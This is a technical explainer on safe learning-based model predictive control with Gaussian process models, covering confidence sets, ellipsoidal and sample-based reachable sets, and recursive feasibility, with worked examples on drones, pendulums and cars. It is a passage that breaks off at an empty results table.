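Dubied and colleagues use a constant β of 3 in their simulation of a small drone flying over a hill, so the stated probability does not apply to that simulation.

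### When noise can also cause violations

So far, the planner has covered every possible noise value, so the noise must be bounded. Lew and colleagues assume noise that is both sub-Gaussian and bounded. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption and guarantees safety with a chosen probability throughout a run without resets. The sub-Gaussian property makes the confidence set valid, and the bound on the noise keeps the reachable sets finite.

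If the planner covers only some of the possible noise, violations can also happen while the model bound holds. The general accounting is

P(violation) ≤ P(not E) + P(violation and E)

With full coverage of bounded noise, the last term is zero. Otherwise, let F be the event that the noise stays within the planned limit for the whole run. A violation can then occur only if E or F fails, so

P(violation) ≤ P(not E) + P(not F)

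Suppose a drone's planner allows for gusts up to a certain strength, and the wind stays below that strength for a whole flight with probability 99%. If the model bound fails with probability at most δ = 5% and its noise assumption still holds, the chance of a constraint violation during the flight is at most 5% + 1% = 6%, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent.

E occurs, meaning the confidence set contains θ, as long as the accumulated noise Wₜ never grows too large relative to the data. Conditioning on E therefore changes the distribution of the noise, including noise that has yet to enter the system, so the risk from noise cannot be calculated from the original distribution once E is assumed.

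For example, suppose the noise is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability at each of four steps, and let E be the event that its running sum stays between −2 and 2. E has probability 75%. If the first two values are both +1, the third is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Given E, however, the third must be −1, since +1 would bring the sum to 3. Conditioned on E, the noise therefore depends on its past, and its mean at the third step, given the first two values, is −1 instead of zero. A calculation that assumed E and then relied on independence or zero mean would be wrong.

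Bounded noise avoids the problem because the planner has checked every allowed noise sequence, so it doesn't matter which ones E makes more likely. When using F, the designer computes P(not F) from the original distribution, without assuming E. A third option is to condition only on what has already happened, since the assumptions about future noise still hold given the past.

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, take this third route for linear systems with unbounded Gaussian noise. Their controller ignores the most recent measurements when it estimates the model. Given the older data, the control rule for those last few steps is therefore fixed, and the current state is exactly Gaussian. If the controller used the newest measurements, its control rule would depend on the recent noise, and the state would generally not be Gaussian.

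They then divide δ into ω for model error and δ − ω for noise. With probability at least 1 − ω, the older data lead to a control rule that leaves enough room for the noise. Given such data, the noise causes a violation with probability at most δ − ω, so the total is at most δ. With δ = 5%, reserving ω = 0.1% for model error raises the safety margin only slightly, from 1.645 to about 1.655 standard deviations. However, their constraint is pointwise, so violations can still add up over a run.

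### The tube in the example

The system with one unknown number illustrates how much performance a certificate sacrifices. Its state follows x⁺ = ax + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.05, and the confidence set after some exploration was a = â ± 0.161. Suppose the estimate is â = 1.1 and the state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1. The task is to hold the state at a set-point r as close to 1 as possible. This task is common in process plants, where the most profitable operating point often lies near a limit.

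If the estimate were exact and there were no noise, the constant input r − âr would hold the state at r. The controller adds feedback of −â times the deviation from r:

u = r − âr − â(x − r) = r − âx

Inserting this into the dynamics gives

x⁺ = r + (a − â)x + w

On the event E, the model error contributes at most 0.161|x|, which is at most 0.161 inside the limits. The noise contributes at most 0.05. From any permitted state, the next state is therefore at most r + 0.211, and it stays within the limit if

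r ≤ 0.95 − 0.161 ≈ 0.79

The lower limit is far away, so the state then stays within its limits forever. If a were known, the set-point could be 0.95, so uncertainty about the model lowers it by 0.16. This result depends on the width of the interval around â, not on the value of â.

With δ = 5%, the probability that the state ever exceeds 1 is at most 5%. The controller can also keep learning. After roughly 600 steps near the set-point, the squared states would sum to about 400, and the interval would shrink to ±0.018. The certified set-point would then rise to about 0.93 without increasing δ, because the event E already covers the later intervals.

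Without feedback, the same plan fails almost at once. Suppose the state starts at r = 0.789 and the controller plans to apply the constant input r − âr, whatever happens. The deviation from r after k steps, eₖ, then follows

eₖ₊₁ = a eₖ + (a − â)r + w

In the worst case a is 1.261, so each deviation grows by about a quarter before new errors are added. The limit allows a deviation of at most 0.211.

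| Step | Largest deviation with feedback | Largest deviation without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.682 |

With feedback, the largest deviation levels off at 0.211, but without it the certificate fails at step two. Better knowledge of a would only delay the failure. Even if a were known to be exactly 1.1, noise alone could push the state past the limit at step four.

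An MPC controller without planned feedback still measures the state and corrects its course after each step, but its plan doesn't account for those corrections, so the controller rejects a set-point that it could hold safely. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with a feedback rule fixed beforehand and let the optimizer choose only the inputs that the rule then corrects.

### Why propagating the variance gives a weaker promise

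Most MPC controllers that use Gaussian processes predict a mean and a variance for each future state and require the mean to stay a certain number of standard deviations away from the limit. They do not check every model in a confidence set. Dubied and colleagues note that such controllers have worked well in experiments on various robots but largely lack guarantees that they satisfy their constraints.

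The first prediction is exact under the Gaussian process model, because the current state is known. The second has to start from an uncertain state, which means averaging over all the states the system might be in:

variance of g at z = average of σₙ²(z) + variance of μₙ(z)

Here z is the uncertain state-input pair. The first term reflects uncertainty about g, and the second how uncertainty about the state spreads through the estimate. The resulting distribution is generally not Gaussian and has no simple formula, so planners approximate it with a Gaussian. To do this, they may linearize the model around the mean, compute the exact mean and variance for certain kernels, or pass a few representative points through the model.

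Scampicchio and colleagues compare these three approximations on a Gaussian process with 15 data points. The true output distribution has two peaks. All three approximations get its mean right but have only one peak. Linearization overestimates the spread in this case but can underestimate it in others. A planner repeats the approximation at every step of its horizon and normally has no bound on the accumulated error.

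Repeating one-step predictions also treats the model error as independent from one step to the next. Suppose the planner in the example without feedback does this, using a Gaussian around 1.1 for a. After ten steps, the true standard deviation caused by the error in a is, to first order, about three times what the planner computes. Lew and colleagues list confidence sets that hold jointly over time as one possible remedy. Another is to sample whole functions from the Gaussian process and simulate a separate trajectory with each one.

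With feedback, the accumulation largely disappears, and the variance method compares better. Suppose the planner treats a as Gaussian with standard deviation 0.025 and the noise as Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05. It can then choose a set-point of about 0.91, well above the certified 0.79, while keeping the predicted chance of exceeding 1 at 5% per step. Most of this gap comes from the width of the interval rather than from how the planner propagates uncertainty. Checking every a in the textbook interval of ±0.049 would allow a set-point of 0.90, though without a guarantee for all times.

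But the two set-points have different guarantees. If the noise were Gaussian and the estimate perfect, a controller at 0.91 would exceed the limit in about 3.6% of steps, and its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation would be under 3%. A pointwise constraint allows this, so the calculation is still correct.

To get a joint guarantee, some designers cut off the Gaussian process distribution at a high quantile and treat the result as a hard limit on the model error. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that this is reliable for only one step ahead. If the limit covers 95% of the distribution at each point and a trajectory passes through 20 points with independent errors, the limit holds at all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a robust plan built on it is guaranteed to satisfy its constraints with only that probability.

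Approximate predictions do not compromise safety if they affect only performance. In the method of Koller and colleagues, the controller plans two trajectories that begin with the same input. One uses approximate variance propagation to estimate long-term cost, and may extend further ahead. The other uses the confidence set and must return to the safe region without leaving X. If the cost prediction is poor, the robot may waste time or energy, but it applies an input only if the second trajectory satisfies every constraint.

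## How are the reachable states computed, and how cautious is the result?

A planner can rarely compute a reachable set exactly. After two or three steps, the possible states form a curved region whose shape depends on infinitely many candidate models. Planners therefore compute a simpler, larger set that contains the reachable set. A plan that is safe for the larger set is also safe for the true one, so the guarantee still holds. But the excess size makes the planner reject some safe plans, and the excess can grow quickly with the number of steps.

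### Propagating ellipsoids

Koller and colleagues enclose the possible states in an ellipsoid at each step. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes this kind of set propagation as a robust alternative to propagating a mean and a variance. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q consists of all states x with

(x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1

An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q has half-axes whose lengths are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Q. Ellipsoids are suited to computing reachable states because a linear map turns one ellipsoid into another. Multiplying every state in the ellipsoid by a matrix A gives an ellipsoid with centre Ap and shape matrix AQAᵀ.

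Real dynamics are nonlinear, so the planner uses a linear approximation and adds a margin for the approximation error. Suppose the current state lies in the ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, and the planned input is u. The planner then takes four steps.

1. It linearizes the known model h around the centre. If A is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the state, the linearized model maps the ellipsoid to one with shape matrix AQAᵀ. The new centre is h(p, u) + μ(p, u), where μ is the learned estimate of g.
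2. It takes the confidence width at the centre, βσ(p, u), as the margin for the error of the learned model there.
3. It widens the margin to cover the rest of the ellipsoid. If ℓ is the longest half-axis, no state is further than ℓ from the centre. If g changes by at most G per unit of distance, it differs from its value at the centre by at most Gℓ. If the slope of h changes by at most H per unit of distance, the linearization error is at most ½Hℓ². The total margin for coordinate j is

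 dⱼ = βσⱼ(p, u) + Gℓ + ½Hℓ²

4. These margins form a box. The planner encloses the box in an ellipsoid, then encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third.

The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, but there is a formula for one that contains it. With m state coordinates, the complete one-step update is

p⁺ = h(p, u) + μ(p, u)

Q⁺ = (1 + 1/s) AQAᵀ + (1 + s) D

where D is the diagonal matrix with entries m·dⱼ². Any positive number s gives a valid enclosure. Koller and colleagues choose the s that minimizes the sum of the squared half-axes, which is the square root of tr(AQAᵀ)/tr(D), where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The planner repeats the update for each step of the horizon. It starts from a measured state, so at first Q and ℓ are zero and only the confidence width contributes. Koller and colleagues treat motion without process noise, but for bounded noise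 a planner can add the noise limit to dⱼ.

Checking the result against a linear limit vᵀx ≤ b takes one line:

vᵀp + √(vᵀQv) ≤ b

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre toward the limit, in the units of b. For example, let p = (0.7, 0) and Q be diagonal with entries 0.04 and 0.25. For the limit x₁ ≤ 1, the left side is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so every state in the ellipsoid satisfies the limit. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the left side is 0.7 + √0.29 ≈ 1.24, so some states in the ellipsoid violate it. Because the check is an explicit formula, an optimizer can use it as an ordinary constraint.

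The same formulas apply to planned feedback, where the input is k + K(x − p) with K fixed beforehand, if A + BK replaces A. Here B contains the derivatives of h with respect to the input. A good choice of K contracts the ellipsoid towards its centre. The inputs form an ellipsoid with centre k and shape matrix KQKᵀ, which the planner checks against the input limits in the same way. With feedback, the distance in step 3 must include the change in the input.

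*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (August 2026) still uses this scheme, but with a faster approximation to the Gaussian process. The scheme requires only a valid confidence band from the learned model, so the safety argument of Koller and colleagues applies with the new band in place of the old one.

### Treating g as constant or as a slope

Step 3 treats the learned model as constant across the ellipsoid, which can waste a great deal of margin. Koller and colleagues also give a version that linearizes μ along with h. The matrix A then contains the derivatives of both, and the margin becomes

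dⱼ = β(σⱼ(p, u) + Sℓ) + ½(H + M)ℓ²

where S limits how fast σ changes and M limits how fast the slope of μ changes. All these constants belong to functions that the controller knows, whereas G belongs to the unknown g.

The difference is clear in the earlier example, x⁺ = ax + u + w, where â = 1.1 with an interval of ±0.161, the noise is at most 0.05 and the set-point is 0.789. The known part is h = u, and the planned feedback is K = −1.1. With one state coordinate, ellipsoids are intervals and the enclosures in step 4 add nothing. At the set-point, the confidence width and the noise together contribute 0.127 + 0.05 = 0.177.

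If the planner treats g as constant, it must use G = 1.5, the designer's limit on |a|. It also adds the feedback to the spread, because h alone contains nothing for the feedback to counteract. A half-width of ℓ therefore becomes 0.177 + (1.1 + 1.5)ℓ. If the planner linearizes μ, the estimated slope of 1.1 and the feedback of −1.1 cancel, and the half-width becomes 0.177 + 0.161ℓ.

| Step | Half-width with g treated as constant | Half-width with μ linearized |
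|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.210 |

The set-point allows a deviation of 0.211. Linearizing μ gives the same certificate as the earlier direct calculation, while the constant version fails at the second step. A designer could also avoid much of the loss by including a good estimate of the slope in h, which leaves a flatter g to learn.

### Why the ellipsoids grow

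With several coordinates, the enclosures themselves make the result more cautious. An ellipsoid around a box with m coordinates has half-axes √m times the box's half-widths. With four coordinates, the ellipsoid is twice as wide as the box in every coordinate and has about five times its volume. The next step starts from this larger set, so the excess compounds. The constants G, H, S and M add to the excess because they are usually worst-case values over the whole operating region, even if the functions are nearly linear around the planned trajectory.

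Dubied and colleagues point out that methods based on boxes or balls often produce exponentially growing sets even for stable linear systems. For example, a system might rotate its state by 45° and shrink it by 10% at each step. If the initial states fill an upright square of half-width 1, the upright square that encloses them after one step must have a half-width of 0.9·√2 ≈ 1.27. Repeating this for ten steps gives a half-width of about 11, although every actual state is only 35% as far from the origin as it was at the start. A circle would shrink by 10% per step. Ellipsoids therefore handle linear motion well, but Dubied and colleagues note that accumulating linearization errors can make them grow exponentially too.

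Their own controller describes the tube by a single number, its size. Before the controller runs, they construct a way of measuring distance, called a contraction metric, under which feedback brings any two trajectories closer together at a known rate. The tube shrinks with this contraction and grows with the confidence width and the disturbances along the plan. Prediction takes little compute because the planner only has to calculate one extra number alongside the planned trajectory. For some nonlinear systems, however, the numerical search for a suitable metric fails, and the method can't be used.

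A further source of caution would remain even if every enclosure were exact. Step-by-step propagation lets the model error take its worst value at each step independently, although the true g is one fixed function. Suppose the deviation from a plan follows

e⁺ = −0.9e + d

where d is an unknown constant with |d| ≤ 0.1. Starting from zero with d = 0.1, the deviation is 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.091, and it never exceeds 0.1. A planner that allows d to change sign from step to step obtains bounds of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, which approach 1. The tube ends up ten times as wide as the largest deviation that any constant d can cause.

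The loss depends on the system. In the example with one unknown coefficient and no feedback, the largest a gives the largest upward deviation at every step, so allowing a to vary does not raise the upper edge of the tube. In general, though, assuming the worst case at each step adds up errors that would partly cancel in reality, so the planner may leave far too much margin. Treating model error as random noise has the opposite effect.

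In a simulation by Koller and colleagues, the size of the ellipsoids limited how far ahead a controller could usefully plan as it explored the dynamics of an inverted pendulum. The controller could visit a state only if it had a plan that returned to a safe region within the horizon. With a horizon of one step, it could hardly leave that region. Four steps worked best. With five, the ellipsoid at the end of the plan was often too large to fit into the safe region, and exploration slowed. These experiments used β = 2, which is smaller than the theory requires, so fully certified ellipsoids would have been even larger.

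### Simulating whole functions

To account for g being fixed, a planner can draw complete functions from the Gaussian process and simulate the plan with each one. Each simulated trajectory then uses one function from beginning to end. In the example with constant d, each simulation would use one value of d, so no trajectory would contain the alternating errors that widen the tube.

A computer can't store a random function's value at every point, but it needs only the values along the trajectory. It draws the value of g at the first state and input, adds this value to the data as if it were a measurement, and computes the next state. It then draws the next value from the updated Gaussian process. If the trajectory returns close to an earlier point, the new value will be close to the old one.

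In *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) built a controller on this idea and compared three ways of predicting a pendulum's motion over 31 steps. They used the spread of 200,000 sampled functions as the reference. Variance propagation with a linearized model produced sets that were much too small, while the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues were much too large. The sets from 20 sampled functions came close to the reference.

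Sampling 20 functions was also fast. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, planning with one iteration of the optimizer took about 32 milliseconds per step, within the 60 milliseconds between inputs to the car. With 80 functions, planning took about 111 milliseconds.

However, a finite number of simulated trajectories covers only part of the reachable set, so the true trajectory may lie outside the part they cover. The 2024 paper proves that, if the confidence set contains g, some sampled value at any point comes arbitrarily close to the true one as the number of samples grows without limit. It gives no probability for 20 samples or any other finite number.

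### How many samples are enough?

A finite number suffices if the planner adds a margin around each trajectory, as Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, prove. They choose a tolerance ε and draw enough functions that at least one of them differs from g by less than ε everywhere in the domain. Suppose the noise is at most w̄ and the true dynamics magnify the distance between two states by a factor of at most L per step. After k steps, the trajectory of the close sample then differs from the real one by at most

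(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Nobody knows which sample is close, so the planner puts a ball of this radius around every simulated trajectory. The union of the balls contains the real state. The method still propagates an error step by step, but the error includes only the noise and the small remainder ε, instead of the full width of the confidence band.

Let N be the number of functions drawn. The theorem says that at least one is close enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

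N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − exp(−(C + φ(ε))))

Before any data arrive, a function drawn from the Gaussian process stays between −ε and ε everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ε)), called the small ball probability. Data only concentrate the draws, so a function drawn after learning stays within ε of the posterior mean μ with at least this probability.

The planner needs a draw near g, though, and g may be some way from μ. For a single Gaussian number, the density s standard deviations from the mean is exp(−s²/2) times the density at the mean. Similarly, the chance that a sampled function lands within ε of g is at least exp(−½‖g − μ‖²) times the chance that it lands within ε of μ, where the norm measures distance relative to the uncertainty that remains given the data. This norm is unknown, but the RKHS norm bound B and a self-normalized confidence bound give a number C, computable from the data,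 that is at least ½‖g − μ‖² with probability 1 − δ/2.

Each draw therefore succeeds with probability at least q = exp(−(C + φ(ε))). The draws are independent, so all N fail with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ. The theorem's condition on N makes this at most δ/2, and adding the two failure probabilities gives at most δ.

This argument holds even if g is not a random draw from the Gaussian process, whereas scenario methods, which also plan against sampled models, need the true function and the samples to come from the same distribution. The probability in the theorem covers both the noise in the data and the controller's random sampling, so two controllers with identical data could have different outcomes.

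The number of samples grows exponentially with C + φ(ε). For δ = 0.05 the theorem gives:

| C + φ(ε) | Samples required |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26 |
| 5 | 546 |
| 10 | about 81,000 |
| 15 | about 12 million |
| 20 | about 1.8 billion |

By comparison, reducing δ from 5% to 0.01% multiplies the required number of samples by only about 2.7. But 20 samples would satisfy the theorem at δ = 5% only if each sample had about a 17% chance of being close to g everywhere.

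The exponent φ(ε) rises as the tolerance ε shrinks. For a squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, φ(ε) grows no faster than a constant times (log(1/ε))^(d+1), and for rougher Matérn kernels the known bound grows like a power of 1/ε. If the constant were 1 and g had two inputs, the bound for the squared-exponential kernel would be about 12 at ε = 0.1 and 98 at ε = 0.01. With several unknown outputs, one draw must be close in all of them, so their exponents add.

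The assumed complexity of g matters just as much. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the theorem for functions drawn before any data arrive. The exponent for each output is then ½B² + φ(ε). Doubling B from 2 to 4 multiplies the required number of samples by about 400 for one output and by about 66 million for three. In the ellipsoid method, the same change would at most double the confidence width. Vignola and colleagues describe the theorem's sample requirement as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples gave safe behaviour in practice.

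The example with one unknown coefficient shows how conservative the required number of draws can be. With half of δ = 0.05 reserved for the confidence set, the interval is a = â ± 0.166, and values of a drawn from the Gaussian process have a standard deviation of about 0.05. For ε = 0.01, φ(ε) is about 4.8. Even with C = 5.5, the smallest value that covers the whole interval, the theorem requires about 118,000 draws. A direct calculation shows that about 5,500 are enough if a lies at the edge of the interval. Seventeen evenly spaced values would cover the interval without random draws. Such a grid works well for one unknown, but its size multiplies with each additional unknown, and a general function has infinitely many.

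### A lane change with both methods

Prajapat and colleagues (2025) compare sampled sets with the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues on a simulated car making an evasive lane change. The car's state consists of its position, heading and speed. The effect of acceleration on speed is known, but the planner has to learn three functions that describe how heading and steering angle affect the position and heading. It learns them from 45 noise-free measurements on a regular grid. The manoeuvre lasts about three seconds (51 steps of 60 milliseconds). Both methods predict the effect of the same inputs, which an optimizer had computed using the true dynamics.

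The ellipsoids grew exponentially and were already extremely conservative after 14 steps, less than a second into the manoeuvre. Beyond that they became too large for the computer to handle. The sampled sets covered all 51 steps. Prajapat and colleagues computed them with 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions, and the sets became tighter as the number grew. With enough samples, the predicted states stayed within the track. The paper plots the sets without stating their widths, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

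All three sample sizes satisfy the theorem because Prajapat and colleagues fixed N and δ = 0.01 first, then used the theorem to find the corresponding tolerance ε. The three sizes correspond to exponents of roughly 4, 8 and 15. The guarantee is as strong with 200 functions as with 20 million, but the balls have to be larger. Beyond a certain number, additional samples reduced ε only slightly.

In this experiment, however, the 99% guarantee is only as reliable as an estimate of the small ball probability. No exact formula gives this probability for the car, so Prajapat and colleagues estimated it by counting how many sampled functions stayed close to the mean. A proven upper bound on φ(ε) would remove the problem, but could require many more samples.

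The conditions also favoured sampling. The noise limit was only 10⁻⁶, and noise is the part of the uncertainty that the sampling method still propagates step by step. A linear feedback rule and a suitable measure of distance reduced L to 1.0016, so the radius of the balls after 51 steps was only about 53 times the one-step remainder. With L = 1.1, it would have been about 1,280 times the remainder. On a system with strong noise or poor feedback, the balls could account for most of the set's size, and the advantage over ellipsoids would shrink.

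The lane change tested only prediction, because no controller replanned the manoeuvre with 20 million functions. Prajapat and colleagues tested a complete controller on a pendulum with one unknown function and 36 data points. With ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, the theorem required 70 samples, a number that again relied on an estimated small ball probability. The controller discarded sampled functions that new measurements contradicted, and it brought the pendulum upright without violating a constraint. One iteration of the optimizer took about 105 milliseconds on a fast processor and graphics card, but the simulated pendulum needed a new input every 15 milliseconds, so the certified controller would have been about seven times too slow for a real version of this pendulum on that hardware.

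## How does the controller make sure it always has a safe plan?

A joint chance constraint must hold for the whole run, but a tube covers only the steps of a single plan. Learning-based controllers usually cover the steps after that by making every plan end in a terminal safe set, from which a backup controller can take over. They also need a way to ensure that they always have such a plan.

### Why a safe finite plan is not enough

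Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 25 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. A planner that checks only the next second won't detect this, because the car covers at most 20 m in that time.

The example with one unknown coefficient has the same problem once its input is limited. The state follows x⁺ = ax + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.05, the confidence set is a = 1.1 ± 0.161, and the constraints are |x| ≤ 1 and now also |u| ≤ 0.2. At x = 0.8 the strongest correction is u = −0.2. If the controller applies it at every step, the next three states in the worst case are 0.859, 0.933 and 1.026. A planner with a two-step horizon would accept this plan, although the third state breaks the limit. If a is 1.261, the state grows even without noise, because 1.261 · 0.8 − 0.2 is about 0.809.

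The backup controller u = −1.1x respects the input limit as long as |x| ≤ 0.18. On the event E, it brings any state in this interval to within 0.161 · 0.18 + 0.05 ≈ 0.08 of zero at the next step, so the state never leaves the interval. The interval can therefore serve as a terminal safe set. A plan that ends in it is safe for all time, since the controller can follow the planned inputs and then switch to the backup.

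The terminal safe set can be much smaller than the region in which the system operates. Schoellig and colleagues note that a set around a local linear controller is enough, because planning over the horizon enlarges the region of certified states. In the example, a one-step horizon certifies states up to 0.26, four steps up to 0.42, and eight steps up to 0.51, provided the planned corrections get smaller as the state nears zero. No horizon can certify states beyond 0.575, where the strongest correction is just enough to stop the state from growing in the worst case. The controller solves an optimization problem at every step rather than computing the region of certified states explicitly. This moves computation from the design stage to run time.

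Koller and colleagues assume slightly less about the backup controller. It may let the state leave the safe region again, provided that the state stays within X. For a car, they suggest a simple linear controller that stabilizes it near the centre of its lane.

### How a model update can remove every plan

A planning problem is recursively feasible if having a solution now implies that it will have one at every later step. The usual proof reuses the old plan. Suppose the inputs u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ lead to the terminal safe set. After applying u₀, the controller keeps the remaining inputs and appends one input from the backup controller. If the model is exact and there is no noise, the new state is the predicted one, so the shifted plan meets every constraint and ends in the terminal safe set again. The same argument applies at every later step, so the designer only has to check that a plan exists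 at the start.

With an uncertain model, the argument still holds if the new reachable sets lie inside the old ones. Measuring the state helps because it replaces a set of possible states with a single point. Updating the model can break this containment. Dubied and colleagues point out that new data narrow the error band of a Gaussian process but also shift the mean, so the new band might not lie inside the old one.

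In the example, the old interval for a runs from 0.939 to 1.261. Suppose new data give 1.17 ± 0.12, or 1.05 to 1.29, which is narrower but has a higher upper end. From x = 0.51, an eight-step plan reaches the terminal safe set for every a in the old interval. Under the new interval, the worst-case state after eight steps is still 0.46, outside the terminal safe set, so the planner finds no acceptable plan. The old plan still works, however, because on E both intervals contain a, so a is at most 1.261.

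One remedy is to intersect the confidence sets. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, a function belongs to the current model set only if it lies within the error bands from all updates so far, so the set can never grow. In the example, the intersection would run from 1.05 to 1.261. Intersecting the sets does not increase the failure probability, because E already covers every update. The terminal safe set must never shrink, since an old plan may end anywhere in it.

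Intersection alone is not enough if the planner centres its tube on the learned mean, because the centre moves with every update. Dubied and colleagues therefore store several of the successive Gaussian processes and let the optimizer choose a weighted combination of their means. The planner can then always reproduce the prediction behind its previous plan. This takes more computation, so the controller drops an old model when the latest plan does not use it. They allowed at most ten models in their drone simulation, with up to 200 data points each. Compared with a fixed model, online updates brought the drone to the terminal set 6% sooner and reduced its tracking cost by 9%.

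The designer can also freeze the model during a run, which preserves recursive feasibility but prevents the controller from learning until the run ends. Some schemes update only between runs, and Dubied and colleagues cite others that accept an update only if the planning problem remains feasible. A controller that uses every update immediately can keep its last safe plan as a backup.

### Falling back on the last safe plan

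Koller and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility. After a step, they cannot guarantee that some feedback rule would place the last ellipsoid of the shifted plan inside the safe region. The planning problem is nonlinear and non-convex, and the system may leave their safe region under the backup controller. Their algorithm keeps the system safe whether or not the planner succeeds:

1. The system starts in the safe region, with a stored plan that uses the backup controller at every step.
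2. At each time step, the controller tries to solve the planning problem. If it finds a solution, this becomes the stored plan.
3. If it finds none, it removes the input it has just used from the stored plan and appends the backup controller at the end.
4. It applies the first input of the stored plan, measures the new state, updates the model and returns to step 2.

Their theorem guarantees that the system is δ-safe under this algorithm. When the controller stored its plan, the plan was safe for every model in the confidence set at that time. On E, this set contained the true dynamics, so the plan takes the real system to the safe region without a violation, and the backup takes over there. This remains true after a model update, even if the plan would fail a check against the new confidence set. It also holds whether the planner failed because no plan existed or because the optimizer did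 not find one.

Other controllers use the same method. In *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026), where the system is deterministic, the controller can fall back on the unused part of an N-step plan for up to N steps before a terminal controller takes over. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a neural network generates whole sequences of inputs. The controller checks each sequence and applies the stored plan if the check fails.

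A stored plan guarantees safety only if the set where it ends, the terminal set, has certain properties. In the neural-network paper, these properties hold by construction for a linear vehicle model and through a certified bound for a robot arm. For a quadcopter and a chain of masses, they have only been checked numerically on a dense sample of states, so the guarantee for these two systems depends on the properties also holding between the samples.

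### Discarding models that the data contradict

Prajapat and colleagues prove that their planning problem stays feasible. Their controller draws a finite number of functions from the Gaussian process before the run. At each step, it simulates one input sequence with every remaining function and requires all trajectories to keep a margin from the limits and end in the terminal set.

After applying the first input and measuring the new state, the controller simulates the remaining inputs again from there. It keeps a function only if the function's new predictions are close to its old ones for the same moments. For the state i steps ahead, they may differ by at most

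cᵢ = Lⁱ(ε + w̄) + 2ε(1 + L + … + Lⁱ⁻¹)

As before, ε is the tolerance within which at least one sampled function matches g, w̄ is the noise limit, and L limits how much the true dynamics magnify distances in one step. (The formula assumes that errors in g enter the state at their original size.)

A function within ε of g always passes this test. It predicts the next state with an error of at most ε + w̄, which the dynamics multiply by at most L at each later step. The second term covers the function's deviation from g in both simulations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the initial sample contains such a function, and the controller never discards it.

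The test also ensures that the shifted plan remains acceptable. The margin for a state i steps ahead is

ξᵢ = c₀ + c₁ + … + cᵢ₋₁

After one time step, a state that was i + 1 steps ahead is only i steps ahead, so its required margin falls from ξᵢ₊₁ to ξᵢ. The difference is cᵢ, the most that any remaining function's prediction can have moved. The terminal set has a similar margin, and one backup input completes the new plan. If the problem has a solution at the start, it therefore has one at every later step, with probability at least 1 − δ. Without discarding, the prediction of a single function far from g could change so much that no plan satisfied all the functions.

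These margins can be large. With L = 1, ε = 0.002 and w̄ = 0.0001, the margin ten steps ahead is 0.201, but the ball around a simulated trajectory needs a radius of only 0.021 to cover the true state. Most of the difference disappears if the designer also has a limit on how much the sampled functions magnify distances. If that limit is also 1, the second term in cᵢ drops out and the margin falls to 0.021.

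Discarding models works much like intersecting confidence sets, since the collection of models can only shrink. However, the controller never draws new functions, so new measurements can rule out bad models but can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

### What each proof takes for granted

Both proofs assume a known bound B on the complexity of g and a backup that the designer supplies in advance. Their other assumptions differ.

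| | Koller and colleagues | Prajapat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A safe input is available at every step, even if planning fails | The planning problem has a solution at every step |
| Start | Any state in the safe region | Any state for which the planner finds a first plan |
| Backup | A controller that keeps the real system within X from anywhere in the safe region | An input that keeps every sampled model in the terminal set, with a margin |
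| Noise | Noisy observations for learning, but no process noise | Process noise with a known limit |
| Smoothness | Known limits on how fast g and the slope of h change, or similar limits for h and the learned model | A known L for the true dynamics |

Koller and colleagues' planner does not have to find a feasible plan at the start because the backup controller provides one. The planner assumes an exact measurement of the current state, although they describe how a set that contains the true state could replace that measurement.

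Assuming a backup exists is demanding, because the designer has to know how to control the system safely in some region before the controller has learned its dynamics. In their simulations, Koller and colleagues computed the backup controllers from the true dynamics, which a real designer would not have. For the pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues instead used only the learned model. They drew 100 functions from the Gaussian process near the upright position and looked for a linear controller that makes the same energy-like quantity decrease for all of them.

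### How the controllers performed in simulation

Koller and colleagues studied exploration on a pendulum that weighs 150 grams, is 50 cm long and has a motor too weak to raise it beyond a certain angle. They set no limits on its state, so only the requirement to end each plan in the safe region kept it from falling. They ran the algorithm for 200 steps without resets and measured how much information the data gave about the unknown dynamics.

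A four-step horizon worked best. Three- and four-step horizons performed similarly after 50 time steps, but the four-step horizon was clearly ahead after 200. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon during the run as the model improves.

In Koller and colleagues' other test, a cart had to balance a pole while moving along a rail. The cart started at −2 and had to reach 2.6 without passing the end of the rail at 3.0 or letting the pole hit the floor. They compared their controller, which had a two-step safety plan, with one that used only approximate chance constraints and had no fallback. They repeated each setting six times, with eight runs per repetition and 50 steps per run. In the table, the horizon is the number of steps over which the controller estimated its cost, and the cost is for the last of the eight runs, averaged over successful ones.

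| Horizon | Failures without safety plan | Failures with safety plan | Cost without safety plan | Cost with safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
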